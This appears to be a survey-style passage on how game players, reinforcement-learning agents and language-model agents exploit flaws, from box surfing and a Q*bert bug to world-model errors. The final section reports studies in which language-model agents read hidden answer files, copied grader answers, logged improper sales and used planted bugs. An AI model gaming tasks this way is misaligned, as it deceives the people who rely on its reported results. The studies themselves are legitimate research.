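| Technique | Players | Agents and search programs |
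|---|---|---|
| Speedslide | Used on A02 from 2011 | Probably used by Yosh's A01 agent; unclear whether it had help |
| Neo-slide | Already common in expert play | Yosh's agent needed a temporary bonus |
| A02 shortcut | Jav, 2022 | Linesight's agent reportedly took a faster route; unclear whether it had help |
| Shortcuts on Yosh's three maps | Found quickly | Missed by Yosh's agent |
| A01 road seam | No earlier find reported | Found by brute-force search, not by training |
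| Knee-scraping in QWOP | Common among beginners | Found by Liao's agent without help |
| Leg swing in QWOP | Used by experts | Liao's agent needed an expert's recordings |
| Spike jump | Standard speedrunning technique | Found by random search |

For the neo-slide and the leg swing, the two techniques that clearly needed help, a clumsy attempt is worse than not trying. Knee-scraping works even when the runner does it badly. The spike jump either works completely or not at all, but random inputs produce it often enough for that not to matter.

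The A01 seam is the only technique in the table that a machine seems to have found first. Even then, Yosh suspected that the track might contain something the agent had missed, and set a different program to look for it.

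## Box surfing in OpenAI's hide-and-seek experiment

In 2019 OpenAI trained agents to play a version of hide-and-seek against opponents that were also learning, whereas Trackmania and QWOP players race against the clock on a course that never adapts to them. *Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula* (Baker, Kanitscheider and colleagues, 2019) describes the experiment, which is probably the closest of any with learned agents to a player community inventing tricks under competition. The experiment's best-known result is box surfing, in which an agent stands on a box and rides it across the floor.

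The game has no community of human players, so we can't use it to test whether agents find the same exploits as people. The experiment does show how an exploit arises and what happens when opponents can respond.

### The game

Two teams of one to three agents play in a simulated arena with walls, boxes and ramps. The hiders try to stay out of the seekers' sight. Agents can grab objects, drag them and lock them in place, and the other team can't unlock them. A game lasts 240 moves. The seekers can't move for the first 96, which gives the hiders time to run away or rearrange the arena.

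After this head start, the hiders earn 1 point for each move when all of them are hidden and lose 1 point if a seeker can see any of them. The seekers earn the opposite. Neither team is rewarded directly for using boxes, ramps or shelters. Seekers who never see a hider finish the 144 scored moves with −144 points. If they get a hider in view for the last 40 moves, they finish with −104 + 40 = −64, so breaking into a hiding place improves their score even late in the game.

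The researchers built the arena in MuJoCo, a physics engine common in robotics research. They trained the agents in self-play with PPO, the method Earl used for the Quake agent. The simulator gave each agent the positions of the objects and other agents in view, so the agents didn't have to interpret images.

### Six strategies

The agents went through six strategies. Quanta Magazine's *Playing Hide-and-Seek, Machines Invent New Tools* gives the approximate number of games they had played when each one appeared.

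| Strategy | Team | Games played |
|---|---|---|
| Running and chasing | Both | Early in training |
| Building shelters | Hiders | 25 million |
| Climbing in with ramps | Seekers | 100 million |
| Locking the ramps away | Hiders | 110 million |
| Box surfing | Seekers | Almost 390 million |
| Locking the boxes first | Hiders | 458 million |

The hiders built their first shelters by pushing boxes and movable walls together and locking them. The seekers learned to push a ramp up to a shelter, climb it and jump in. The hiders then used their head start to drag the ramps to the edge of the arena and lock them there.

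The researchers suspected that no new strategies would follow, because the boxes are too high to climb without a ramp. But about 280 million games later, the seekers learned to move a box next to a locked ramp, climb the ramp onto the box, and ride the box to the shelter, where they could see over the walls. The hiders needed about another 70 million games to learn to lock the boxes before the seekers could move.

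In a run that Baker and colleagues timed, the agents needed 132.3 million games, or nearly 32 billion moves, to start locking the ramps away. That took 34 hours on OpenAI's computers. The agents also needed large batches, meaning that each update to the policy drew on a lot of play. OpenAI reports that with the two smallest batch sizes it tried, the agents never started locking the ramps away in the games allotted to them.

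### How an agent rides a box

A person standing on a crate can't slide it across the floor by pulling on it. The hands pull the crate forwards, but the feet push it backwards just as hard. To move the crate, the person has to push against something else, such as the floor.

The agents don't have this problem. They move because the simulator applies a force directly to their bodies, and it does so whether or not they are touching the ground. Grabbing a box ties it to the agent, so the force moves both of them. In a simplified model, suppose the agent has mass m, the box has mass M, and the friction coefficient between the box and the floor is μ. A force F then accelerates the pair at

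a = F/(m + M) − μg,

provided that F is large enough to overcome the friction. For a real person on a crate, F would be zero. Strafe jumping depends on a similar departure from real physics, since Quake also lets players push themselves along in mid-air.

Surfing is an environment flaw under the definitions used so far. The reward works properly, because a seeker who surfs to a shelter and looks over the wall has found the hiders. OpenAI could have prevented surfing by switching off the force whenever an agent was off the ground, but the researchers left the physics alone and the hiders learned to counter it.

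### Running away and removing ramps

The researchers did step in to stop another exploit. Dharna and colleagues report that the first arena had no outer boundary. The hiders would grab a movable wall and run backwards for the rest of the game, keeping the wall between themselves and the seekers, and they always won. The researchers put walls around the arena and added a penalty for agents that went too far outside it.

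OpenAI's original account makes the trick sound much less common. As Packt Hub paraphrases it, hiders learned to run off with a box "in rare cases" if there was no penalty for leaving. The two accounts may describe different builds of the game. If not, OpenAI's is probably more reliable, because Dharna and colleagues wrote theirs seven years later.

What we can conclude from the fix depends on how common the trick was. If running away always worked, the hiders had no reason to build shelters, and the seekers had nothing to break into. The fix would have made possible everything that followed, including surfing. If only a few hiders ran away, the other strategies might have developed anyway. In either case, surfing came after the fix but used a different flaw that had been there all along.

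The hiders also learned to push a ramp into a corner at just the right angle, so that it went through the wall to where the seekers couldn't reach it. MuJoCo allows objects to overlap slightly and then pushes them apart, so a ramp that an agent forces far enough into a wall can probably come out on the other side. Seekers learned to launch themselves upwards by running at a wall with a ramp at just the right angle.

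The researchers' response to these two tricks is less clear. In a smaller version of the game, Baker and colleagues penalised agents for taking objects out of the play area. That would discourage agents from removing ramps but would not fix the contact physics. In the main game, the hiders settled on locking the ramps inside the arena.

### Which discoveries the researchers wanted

The researchers had hoped to see tool use and, according to Quanta Magazine, had predicted that agents would hide, chase and build forts. None of the first four strategies surprised them, but box surfing did. Baker told the magazine, "We were not expecting that to happen, but it was exciting when it did."

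Baker and colleagues' paper describes surfing less favorably, listing it with running away among "unwanted behaviors". By that standard, surfing was specification gaming. Yet the researchers also counted it as one of the six strategies in their main result, and the sixth strategy exists only because of surfing. The accident made their project more interesting, much as skiing did for Dynamix.

A surprising strategy isn't necessarily an exploit, though. In one variant of the game, the hiders surprised the researchers by trapping the seekers. If they did this with ordinary walls and boxes, it was a clever use of the rules. Locking a ramp at the edge of the arena and forcing it through the wall both keep it from the seekers. The researchers wanted only the first, but the hiders' reward didn't distinguish between them.

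The agents' skill with tools was also narrower than it looked. When OpenAI gave the trained agents a set of new tasks, their hide-and-seek training helped only modestly. They could place objects precisely when building a shelter, but they couldn't readily use that ability elsewhere. A person who discovers that boxes can be ridden might try it in every level of a game, but these results suggest that the agents would have had to relearn much of it in a new environment.

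### What competition contributed

The physics allowed surfing from the first game, but seekers had little use for it until the hiders locked the ramps away. Before the hiders built shelters, a seeker could chase them, and while the ramps were free, it could take one straight to the shelter.

Competition probably also made surfing easier to discover. The trick begins with climbing a ramp, which the seekers had already learned to do to get into shelters. An untrained seeker would have had to discover the whole sequence before its reward improved: bring a box to a ramp, climb up, get onto the box, hold on to it and steer towards the hiders.

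Even so, the seekers took 280 million games to find surfing, about four times as long as the hiders then took to stop it. Competition gave the seekers a strong reason to look for a way in throughout that time, but finding one still depended on a lot of exploration.

Baker and colleagues tried to test the role of competition by training other agents without opponents and rewarding them for novelty. One method, count-based exploration, counts how often an agent has visited each state and gives larger rewards for rarely visited ones. The bonus for the nth visit is usually proportional to 1/√n, so the bonus for the hundredth visit is a tenth of the bonus for the first. Another method, random network distillation, rewards the agent when a neural network makes poor predictions about the agent's observations, which happens mostly in unfamiliar situations.

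OpenAI found that agents rewarded for novelty moved objects around with no obvious purpose, while the hide-and-seek agents built shelters. When the novelty reward depended only on the positions of the boxes, agents had a direct incentive to move them. As the reward took more of the world into account, agents interacted with the objects less, since they could reach new states in many other ways.

This is good evidence that hide-and-seek gives agents a use for tools, but it doesn't isolate the effect of competition, because the two groups had different rewards as well as different opponents. A novelty-seeking agent might ride a box once by accident and earn a bonus, but the bonus would shrink with each repeat, so the agent would have little reason to become good at it.

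A cleaner test would train seekers on their normal reward against hiders that had stopped learning but always built shelters and locked the ramps. If those seekers discovered surfing just as readily, the shelters and locked ramps would be what mattered, not whether the hiders were still improving. Baker and colleagues' comparison can't settle whether the hiders' continued learning matters.

Other results show that competition isn't enough by itself. Agents trained with small batches competed under the same rules but made less progress. Baker and colleagues also found that fewer of the strategies appeared when they varied the arena less from game to game. A seeker that always starts in the same layout may never see a box and a ramp in a convenient arrangement.

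Agents don't always need a learning opponent to master a tool. *Variational Automatic Curriculum Learning for Sparse-Reward Cooperative Multi-Agent Problems* (2021) trained agents to use ramps in the same kind of arena, but as a cooperative task. Training began with the ramp already against the wall and the seeker next to it, then moved on to harder starting positions. This gradual increase in difficulty partly replaced the one that opponents create in hide-and-seek. The researchers could arrange this practice because they already knew that ramps were useful. Nobody at OpenAI knew that surfing was possible, so they could not have arranged similar practice for it.

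### Later versions of the experiment

Mei, Fu and colleagues (2023) repeated the early part of the sequence in *SRL*. They used OpenAI's game and training settings on their own computing system and reached the ramp-locking stage up to five times faster. They also doubled the size of the arena, so the hiders had to search a larger area for objects in the same time. On the same hardware, the agents took almost twice as long to learn to lock the ramps.

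Mei and colleagues describe four stages, ending with ramp locking. OpenAI's agents needed about three and a half times as many games to learn surfing as to learn ramp locking, so reproducing surfing would have taken much more computation. The evidence that agents learn to use and lock ramps is therefore stronger than the evidence for surfing, which still comes mainly from OpenAI's own training.

*Accelerate Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning in Zero-Sum Games with Subgame Curriculum Learning* (2023) also reports four stages, in a smaller game with two hiders, one seeker, one ramp and one box. The hiders start inside a room with one door. Surfing would be unlikely there even with much longer training, because once the hiders block the door with the box and lock the box in place, the seeker has no other box to ride.

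The most recent version uses agents that already know a great deal about the world. In *AgentGarten*, Chi, Miao and colleagues (2026) had OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra play a variant in which one hider prepares the arena and then one seeker takes over. The agents saw only images and moved by writing short Python programs. After each round of five games, they reviewed what had gone wrong and wrote notes for the next round.

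The hiders were building shelters by round 4 (within 20 games), and the seekers were using ramps to cross walls by round 10 (within 50 games). Chi and colleagues warn against comparing these figures directly with the millions of games in OpenAI's experiment, because their agents started with knowledge of what walls and ramps are for. The model's training data may also have included descriptions of the 2019 experiment.

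That knowledge helps most with the uses of tools that people expect. Chi and colleagues highlight three behaviours, none of which relies on a flaw in the physics: a hider blocking an entrance with a panel, a seeker using a ramp to climb over a wall, and a seeker moving the ramp closer after a jump fell short.

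## Exploits first found by agents: Q*bert, StarCraft II and learned simulators

No player could have found box surfing first, because only agents played OpenAI's version of hide-and-seek. Agents have also found new exploits in games that people had played for years, and in learned simulations of those games. Most of these exploits depend on oddly timed inputs, the edges of the research software or errors in a learned model, which players seldom explore or can't reach.

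### A scoring bug in Q\*bert

In Q\*bert, the player hops around a pyramid of cubes, changing each cube's colour by landing on it, and avoids enemies such as Coily. Chrabaszcz, Loshchilov and Hutter (2018), in *Back to Basics*, trained agents on the Atari 2600 version and seven other Atari games, with each game's score as the only objective.

They used an evolution strategy, a method from the 1970s that judges a whole neural network by its final score and ignores which actions earned it. Each round had three steps:

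1. The program made 798 copies of the current network and added small random changes to the 1.7 million weights of each copy.
2. Each copy played one game.
3. The program averaged the changes in the 50 best copies, giving more weight to higher-ranked ones, and applied the result to the network.

The last step weights the copies only by rank. The top copy gets about 8 percent of the weight whether it wins by ten points or a million, so one lucky game can't dominate the training.

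One of the trained agents finished the first level and then kept jumping from cube to cube, apparently at random. For reasons Chrabaszcz and colleagues didn't know, the game stayed on the first level, the cubes blinked, and the agent rapidly collected points, reaching almost a million by the time limit.

The agents didn't find the bug reliably. With the main settings, one of three training runs produced an agent that averaged 263,242 points. The agents from the other two averaged 16,673 and 5,137, far too low for them to have used the bug. Even the successful agent failed to trigger it in 22 of 30 test games. Its network was the same in every game, but each game began with a random wait of up to 30 steps, so small differences in timing were probably enough to make the exploit fail.

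Some human players had already run into the bug, although BBC's *AI finds novel way to beat classic Q\*bert Atari video game* reported that, as far as anyone knew, none had ever discovered it. In a thread that mckafka99 (2018) started on the AtariAge forum, the player FujiSkunk remembered setting it off often enough to recognise it as a bug. FujiSkunk used to pull on the joystick during the end-of-level bonus to get a head start on the next level. They could never trigger the bug consistently, died before using it and hadn't noticed the extra points. In another thread, started by LS650 (2018), a second player recalled seeing it once on a real console.

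Both players posted after the agent's discovery had made the news, which may have affected their memories, but FujiSkunk's details are specific and match what others worked out later. By the end of March 2018, a player called gsampson35 had reproduced the bug on a console, so it wasn't a fault in the researchers' emulator. According to Atari Compendium, a player has to copy the agent's moves and also pause slightly before the first jump after completing the level.

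The cause remains unconfirmed. In LS650's thread, the poster ChildOfCv suggested in 2020 that Coily can end up in a row below the pyramid. The game would then write Coily's horizontal position over the next location in memory, which holds the countdown for the end-of-level bonus. The countdown would never reach zero, so the bonus would never end. ChildOfCv hadn't tested this, but FujiSkunk had also thought that Coily needed to be on the board when the level ended.

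So the agent was probably the first to gain points from the bug, though not the first to trigger it. People have little reason to keep playing once a level is over, and FujiSkunk was thinking about the next level. The agent chose an action at every step, including during the bonus, and its training recorded every extra point.

Chrabaszcz and colleagues also describe an agent that lured an enemy to the edge of the pyramid and jumped off. The enemy followed and died, which earned the agent enough points to replace the life it had lost, and the agent repeated this. Players had already found a nearly identical trick on the other side of the pyramid, which Atari Compendium credits to Tom E. Swingle. With it, a player can score more than 100,000 points without leaving the first level. FujiSkunk also knew the trick and said it worked every time.

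### Leaving the battlefield in StarCraft II

*The StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge* (Samvelyan, Rashid and colleagues, 2019) turned the strategy game StarCraft II into 14 small battles. On one side, a separate agent controls each unit and sees only what is near it. The game's built-in AI, which follows hand-written rules, controls the other side.

Jakob Foerster, one of the researchers, told Dharna and colleagues about early experiments without reward shaping. Rewards were rising, so the team assumed that the agents were learning to fight. When the researchers looked at the behaviour, they saw that the agents had learned to leave the area where the research software controlled them. This returned the units to the game's own AI, which commanded them fairly competently.

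The benchmark's unshaped reward is +1 for a win and −1 for a loss, so agents that lose every battle average −1. If the same AI commands two identical armies, each should win about half the time, for an average near 0. An agent can get this improvement just by continuing to walk in one direction, whereas winning by its own efforts requires choosing targets and coordinating with the other agents.

No player could have found this exploit first, because the boundary was part of the research software, not StarCraft II. The flaw was in the environment, since the agent was correctly rewarded for winning. The researchers fixed it by changing the boundary so that leaving the area no longer brought in the built-in AI.

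The published benchmark also limits how much the game helps the agents' units. An idle unit in StarCraft II normally fights back when attacked. Samvelyan and colleagues gave the agents modified units without this reaction and left the enemy's units unchanged. They said they wanted to encourage agents to explore tactics for themselves, but the change also gives an agent less to gain from letting the game control its unit.

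Agents in the same project exploited the reward. When the researchers rewarded them for damaging an enemy's health or shields, agents fighting the Protoss, an alien race whose shields regenerate, let the shields recover and then attacked them again. A unit that kept recovering could yield more damage than one that was killed, because the agents could keep attacking it until time ran out. Dharna and colleagues write that after the researchers patched this exploit, the agents began leaving the battlefield instead. If so, a new exploit followed a patch, though it used a different flaw and appeared under a different reward.

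### Monsters that never fire

Some agents train in a simulator that is itself a neural network, called a world model. It learns from recordings to predict what happens after each action, and its mistakes become part of the physics the agent experiences.

In *World Models*, Ha and Schmidhuber (2018) trained an agent this way on a level of the shooter Doom. Monsters across the room shoot fireballs at the agent, whose score is the number of steps it survives, up to 2,100. They first recorded 10,000 games of random play. One network learned to compress each frame into 64 numbers, and another learned to predict the next 64 numbers and whether the agent would die. The agent, a simple policy with 1,088 weights, then trained entirely inside these predictions.

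In early experiments, the agent found a way of moving that stopped the monsters from firing at all in some games. When a fireball did begin to form, the agent could move so that it disappeared. The real game has no such rule. Ha and Schmidhuber explain that such a policy usually works by reaching situations unlike those in the model's training data, where the model's predictions are wrong, so it fails in the real game.

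The agent also had an advantage over human players because its input included the prediction network's internal state, which Ha and Schmidhuber compare to having access to a game engine's memory. Readers can try the imagined Doom level in an online version of the paper, but they see only the picture.

To fix this, the researchers made the predictions more random. The network assigns probabilities to several possible futures, and a setting called temperature, τ, controls how often the program picks an unlikely one. In the usual scheme, the program raises each probability to the power 1/τ and rescales the results so they add up to 1. Suppose a monster has a 10 percent chance of firing. At τ = 1.15 this becomes about 13 percent, but at τ = 0.1 it falls to about 3 in 10 billion.

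Ha and Schmidhuber trained agents at five temperatures and then tested them in the real game:

| Temperature | Average score in the model | Average score in the real game |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 2,086 | 193 |
| 0.50 | 2,060 | 196 |
| 1.00 | 1,145 | 868 |
| 1.15 | 918 | 1,092 |
| 1.30 | 732 | 753 |

At the two lowest temperatures, the agents were nearly perfect in the model but did slightly worse in the real game than random play, which averaged 210. At 0.10, the monsters in the model never fired whatever the agent did, so it scored well without a clever exploit and had no reason to learn to dodge. At 1.15, the agent could no longer rely on the model's mistakes, and it beat the previous best real-game score of 820. Higher temperatures added so much randomness that the model was too hard to learn from. The agent with the highest score in the model had the lowest score in the real game, so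 the researchers needed the real game to choose a good temperature.

*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) turns this problem into a formal definition. Write V(π) for the expected return of policy π in the real world and V̂(π) for its expected return in the model. The model is exploitable if there are two policies with

V̂(π₁) > V̂(π₂) but V(π₁) < V(π₂).

In Doom, π₁ could be the policy that makes fireballs vanish and π₂ one that dodges them. The paper proves that exploitation is essentially unavoidable when the set of possible policies is large. Skalse et al. had proved something similar for two rewards in a fixed world, and the newer theory covers both cases. For some finite sets of policies, there are conditions that make a reward safe, but there are no equivalent conditions for world models. However, the newer paper derives a safe horizon, a length of time within which an agent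 can avoid a weaker form of exploitation.

### Robots trained on imagined video

World models have since become much more realistic, and robotics researchers use them because practice on real robots is slow and expensive. *WoVR* (Jiang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) trained robot policies inside a model that generates video of what the robot's camera would show. In one example, the generated video shows a successful grasp where the real gripper fails.

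Such errors grow over time because each generated frame affects the next. They also grow during training, as the policy starts to behave in ways that were rare in the model's training data. If the policy earns reward for simulated successes, training pushes it towards the model's mistakes.

Jiang and colleagues' training curves on LIBERO, a simulated benchmark, fit this account. The policy's success rate could keep rising in the video model while lagging behind in the benchmark itself. The gap narrowed after the researchers retrained the video model on recordings of the improved policy.

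They also tested whether the model just needed more data. With a video model trained on 1,500 recordings of the original policy, the average success rate on two groups of tasks was 75.8 percent. Adding 1,000 more of these recordings raised it only to 77.5 percent, but adding 1,000 recordings of the improved policy instead raised it to 82.5 percent. The new recordings probably helped more because they showed the model what happened in situations the policy now reached. Starting some imagined attempts just before the critical moment also helped, since errors had less time to build up. Without this, the success rate was 79.7 percent.

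This evidence doesn't prove that the policy had found a particular trick like the vanishing fireballs, because a gap between imagined and actual success could also appear if the model overestimated every policy's success. Training still helped despite the errors. On one real robot arm, the average success rate over three tasks rose from 51.1 to 80.0 percent, and on a less precise arm from 15.5 to 28.9 percent. An earlier method without these safeguards also improved both arms, though by less.

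*WoVR+* (2026), a follow-up that adds more camera views and the robot's sense of its own position, still warns that a policy can succeed in imagined sequences but fail on a real robot. *HaWMPO* (2026) also describes errors building up in long imagined sequences.

Another approach is to use an agent to find a world model's errors so that the model can learn from them. *PROWL* (2026) rewards an agent whenever the model predicts badly. When the penalty for departing from a fixed reference policy was too weak, the agent exploited this reward by repeatedly rotating the camera, which produced large errors that taught the model little. A stronger penalty suppressed this behavior, much as a similar penalty kept Faynt close to human play in Melee.

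### What randomising a simulator can fix

Handwritten simulators contain errors too, and programs were exploiting them long before world models became popular. In work published in 1994, Karl Sims evolved the bodies and movements of virtual creatures together. *Evolution in Virtual Worlds* (2017) largely credits his results to accurate physics. But *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (2018, final version 2020), a collection of anecdotes by Lehman and colleagues, reports that the simulator first used Euler's method, which treats speed as constant during each short time step. Swimming creatures evolved to exploit the resulting errors, which can create energy from nothing. If a part swings back and forth at a rate ω, each step of length Δt multiplies its energy by 1 + ω²Δt². With ωΔt = 0.1, the energy grows 2.7 times in 100 steps. After patches removed such exploits, the creatures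 evolved ways of moving that obeyed the laws of physics. In another simulator, creatures shrank to a few cells because small bodies got a longer time step.

Robotics researchers now commonly vary the simulator's settings between attempts, a method called domain randomisation. *Coordinated Humanoid Robot Locomotion with Symmetry Equivariant Reinforcement Learning Policy* (2025) gives a typical list: ground friction, how much objects bounce, the robot's mass and balance, motor strength and the delay before the motors respond.

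Randomising these settings discourages exploits that need particular values. For example, a trick that works only within a narrow range of friction will fail in most attempts, so it may no longer be worth trying unless the agent can tell which setting it is in. Raising the temperature similarly helped in Doom because the agent could no longer rely on one predictable error.

*PolySim* (2025) points out that randomising a simulator's parameters leaves its contact rules, motor models and method of advancing time unchanged. Varying masses and friction wouldn't have corrected the Euler errors behind the swimmers' exploit, and it probably wouldn't have stopped OpenAI's hiders from forcing ramps through walls. PolySim therefore trains a policy in several simulators at once, so a trick that depends on one simulator's contact rules is less likely to work, although a mistake shared by all the simulators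 could still be exploited.

*Sim-to-Real of Humanoid Locomotion Policies via Joint Torque Space Perturbation Injection* (2026) finds a similar limit with motors, because varying a robot's mass and friction can't reproduce the give in its joints. It uses a neural network to disturb the forces at the joints during training, and the policy worked on a real humanoid robot without further training. Both projects measured how well policies cope with unfamiliar physics rather than counting exploits, so they are only indirect evidence that randomisation prevents exploitation.

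Randomisation also can't correct a designer's false assumption about what the physics allows. Dharna and colleagues describe a project in which Batra and colleagues searched for as many different gaits as possible in a simulated humanoid. The team sorted the gaits by how much of the time each foot touched the ground, and assumed that a value of zero was impossible. They then removed the usual rule that ends an attempt when the robot's torso drops too low. The humanoid fell over at once and learned to push itself along with its hips, its feet hardly touching the ground. QWOP players who drag a knee to the finish had found much the same solution.

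## Language-model agents in games and tasks with known flaws

Most of the agents described so far could learn an exploit only after stumbling on it. The Q\*bert agent had to set off the scoring bug by accident, and Yosh's Trackmania agent needed a bonus to keep practising a slide that slowed it down when done badly. A language model, by contrast, has trained on a huge amount of text before it plays anything, including game rules, program code, bug reports and stories about cheats. If it can see a game's code, it can work out what a flaw would allow and use it on the first try.

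A language model can also recognise that a trick is a cheat, because it has usually read instructions describing the intended behaviour. The network that controlled OpenAI's box-surfing seeker received no such description.

Three studies from May 2026 measured how often language-model agents exploit flaws. The flaws were in rules, files, tests and scoring, not physics, and the researchers knew about many of them in advance.

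### A planted bug in Wordle

In *Hack-Verifiable Environments*, Roth, Samanta and colleagues (2026) planted flaws in text versions of well-known games so that a program could detect whenever an agent exploited one. Earlier studies had mostly relied on people or other language models to read transcripts. Alongside each game, the agent gets a small imitation filesystem, which it can explore without using up turns.

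One of the games is Wordle, in which the player normally has six guesses to find a secret five-letter word. The instructions call for five-letter guesses, but the altered game also accepts shorter ones and fills the empty places with letters from the secret word. A one-letter guess therefore reveals most of the answer.

The agent can discover this by reading the game's source code. Before making a guess in one run that allowed only two, a model read the code, called the padding a "cheat mechanism" and planned to use it. An agent trained by reward alone would probably find this bug too, since random typing would soon produce a short guess, but it would learn the trick only after such a guess had worked.

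The other planted flaws are less like physics glitches. In single-player games, the answer is in a hidden file. In two-player games, one file contains the opponent's private instructions, and another lets the agent insert text into what the opponent sees.

Roth and colleagues tested 12 models on 21 games. For most games, each model completed five runs of three games each. A run counted if the agent used the planted flaw at least once.

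| Planted flaw | Average rate | Lowest | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bug in the rules | 34.8% | 8% (Gemini 3.1 Pro) | 50% (Qwen 3.6 Plus) |
| Opponent's instructions | 17.5% | 0% (five models) | 60% (GLM 5.1) |
| Hidden answer | 12.7% | 0% (three models) | 56.3% (Grok 4.1 Fast) |
| Inserting text for the opponent | 3.8% | 0% (seven models) | 31.4% (Gemini 3.1 Pro) |

The models used bugs in the rules most often, and these are the closest of the four to skiing or strafe jumping. Some of this use may be accidental, since a weak player can break a rule without realising it. The rates are also a poor measure of a model's general honesty, since Gemini 3.1 Pro was the least likely to use a bug but the most likely to tamper with what its opponent saw.

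### Flaws in office work and programming

*Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* covers eight settings, most of them closer to office work than to games. In one, the model is a sales agent who is $45,000 short of its quota on the last day of the quarter. The only valid order in its email is worth about $30,000, so it can reach the quota only by recording a sale it shouldn't, such as one that belongs to a colleague. In two others, the model writes a program that must pass a set of tests, one of which expects a wrong answer.

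Two of the settings have a built-in comparison. In one, a customer service agent is supposed to send every customer a link for rating its work. The researchers subtracted how often it left out the link for friendly customers from how often it did so for rude ones, so that forgetfulness wouldn't count as gaming. In the other, they compared how an email assistant treated a message suggesting a better email assistant with how it treated one suggesting a better Slack assistant.

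Every leading model in the study sometimes gamed its task in most settings. Grok 4 did so most often, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4 did so least often.

In *Reward Hacking Benchmark*, Thaman (2026) looked for exploits in tasks with no deliberately planted bugs. The agents used a command line and Python for data processing, log analysis, program optimisation and file reconstruction. As is common in public benchmarks, they could access some of the grading material.

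One task required the agent to find certain records in a large log, which takes about eight steps when done honestly. OpenAI's o3 found a file meant for the grader and copied the answers from it in two steps. The benchmark scores correctness and honesty separately, so it counted this run as both correct and an exploit. Thaman checked 50 flagged runs by hand and disagreed with three of the flags. Thaman also checked 50 unflagged runs and found no exploits.

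Exploit rates for the 13 models ranged from zero, for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5, to 13.9 percent for DeepSeek-R1-Zero. These can't be compared directly with the rates in the Wordle study, where opening a planted file was enough to count. The companies have also released newer models since, so the comparisons within each study are more useful than the rates themselves.

### Training and reasoning

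Reinforcement learning that teaches a model to reason appears to make exploits more common. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* compares four pairs of openly available models, each pair being a model before and after such training. The rate of exploits rose in all four pairs, by 32 to 170 percent of the earlier model's rate. The smallest increase was in a pair whose earlier model had already learned from examples of other models' reasoning.

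The increase averaged 301 percent in programming settings and 43 percent in the others. All of these models had trained on programming problems, so they may have learned similar exploits there. But some of the earlier models also struggled to make progress on the more complicated tasks, and a model that doesn't get far enough in a task has no chance to cheat.

Thaman's comparison of two DeepSeek models partly addresses that objection. DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1-Zero share their design and initial training, but R1-Zero's later training relied much more on reinforcement learning. V3 exploited tasks 0.6 percent of the time and R1-Zero 13.9 percent, although their success rates were similar, at 77.8 and 81.2 percent. Greater skill is therefore unlikely to explain most of the difference in exploitation.

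Based on the stated sample sizes, each model had about 275 scored attempts, so the comparison is between roughly two exploits and 38. Some of the figures for individual kinds of task are harder to believe. V3's reported rate on one kind is 0.4 percent, although a single exploit there should have been more than 1 percent.

Reinforcement learning doesn't always produce a high exploit rate. Claude Opus 4.5 had the best success rate of all 13 models and no recorded exploits on the standard tasks. Thaman groups it with models for which reinforcement learning is one part of a broader training process aimed at safety and helpfulness. The older Claude 3.7 Sonnet had an exploit rate of 3.9 percent.

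Letting a trained model reason for longer has a weaker effect. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* compares low and high reasoning settings for six models. For some of them, the settings were limits of 2,480 and 16,000 tokens (the short pieces of text that a model reads and writes). All six exploited flaws more at the high setting, but for three of them the difference was within the margin of error.

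Every model also had at least one setting in which more reasoning led to fewer exploits. The two Claude models exploited at least as much with no reasoning as with a lot of it. So reasoning can lead a model to an exploit or give it time to reconsider.

None of the studies shows how much training text about games, bugs or cheating contributes to a model's exploiting flaws. To test that, researchers would need a similar model trained without such text.

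### Harder tasks

Agents also exploited flaws more often when the task was harder to solve honestly. Roth and colleagues gave five models three puzzles at five levels of difficulty. They made Wordle harder by cutting the guesses from six to two, and the Tower of Hanoi harder by adding disks. The rate of exploitation rose steadily with difficulty for most models and games.

In the Tower of Hanoi, an exploit can save far more moves when the puzzle is harder. The player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, and may never put a larger disk on a smaller one. With n disks this takes at least 2ⁿ − 1 moves. The planted bug lets the player ignore the size rule, so the player can move every disk except the largest to the spare peg, move the largest to its destination, and move the others on top of it. This takes 2n − 1 moves. The bug cuts the solution from seven moves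 to five with three disks, and from 127 to 13 with seven.

Thaman made the tasks harder to solve honestly while leaving the opportunities to cheat unchanged. The harder versions had more data, tighter limits and extra hidden checks, and a typical honest solution took 23 steps instead of 12.

| Model | Standard tasks | Harder tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.0% | 1.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.0% | 1.8% |
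| GPT-4o | 0.9% | 4.1% |
| o3 | 11.8% | 19.6% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Zero | 13.9% | 22.3% |

All 13 models had higher rates on the harder tasks. The increases for the two Claude models are too small to be convincing individually, but a rate of zero on easy tasks is weak evidence about the rate on hard ones.

When Thaman linked tasks into chains, exploits became much more common at the fifth step. In every kind of task, this was the first step that agents could not check themselves, because the grader used hidden data.

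Making an exploit harder to find reduces its use. Roth and colleagues hid the Wordle answer at six levels of difficulty, from a file whose location was given in the instructions to an encrypted answer. Qwen 3.6 Plus and Kimi K2.5 read the file every time when told its location and never at the other levels. Their low rates elsewhere may therefore come from not looking rather than from restraint, although they may have taken the directions as permission.

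A language model can also carry a discovery from one game to the next without further training. In runs of ten Wordle games with a continuous memory, models often played several games before they first opened the answer file. After that, they nearly always used it again. Finding the file takes most of the effort, so a model that remembers where it is can cheat again with little effort. This is a simpler explanation than calling the behavior "addictive", as Roth and colleagues do. Tribes players likewise had little reason to give up skiing once they knew how.

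### Instructions and patches

Roth and colleagues tested five models with three instructions: a plain instruction to win, an instruction to follow the rules, and an explicit ban on exploits. All five cheated less with each stricter instruction, but the rate of cheating never reached zero. Pressure had little effect. Some models were told they would be replaced if they lost, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro cheated less under greater pressure.

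More specific bans can work very well. In the sales task in *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models*, an instruction against the relevant exploits brought the rate of exploitation close to zero, but the same approach did much less in the programming tasks with a faulty test. The researchers point out that real users usually couldn't write such a specific ban because they wouldn't know about the exploit in advance. Game designers have the same problem, since they couldn't have banned skiing before someone discovered it.

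Another approach is to give the model an honest alternative. In a data-entry task, models had to summarise several files, one of which was empty, and some invented a summary for it. When the instructions allowed them to skip impossible items, the rate of invented summaries fell below 3 percent for every model except Grok 4, which fell to 7 percent. An agent trained on a game's score seldom has this option, because admitting that it is stuck adds nothing to its score.

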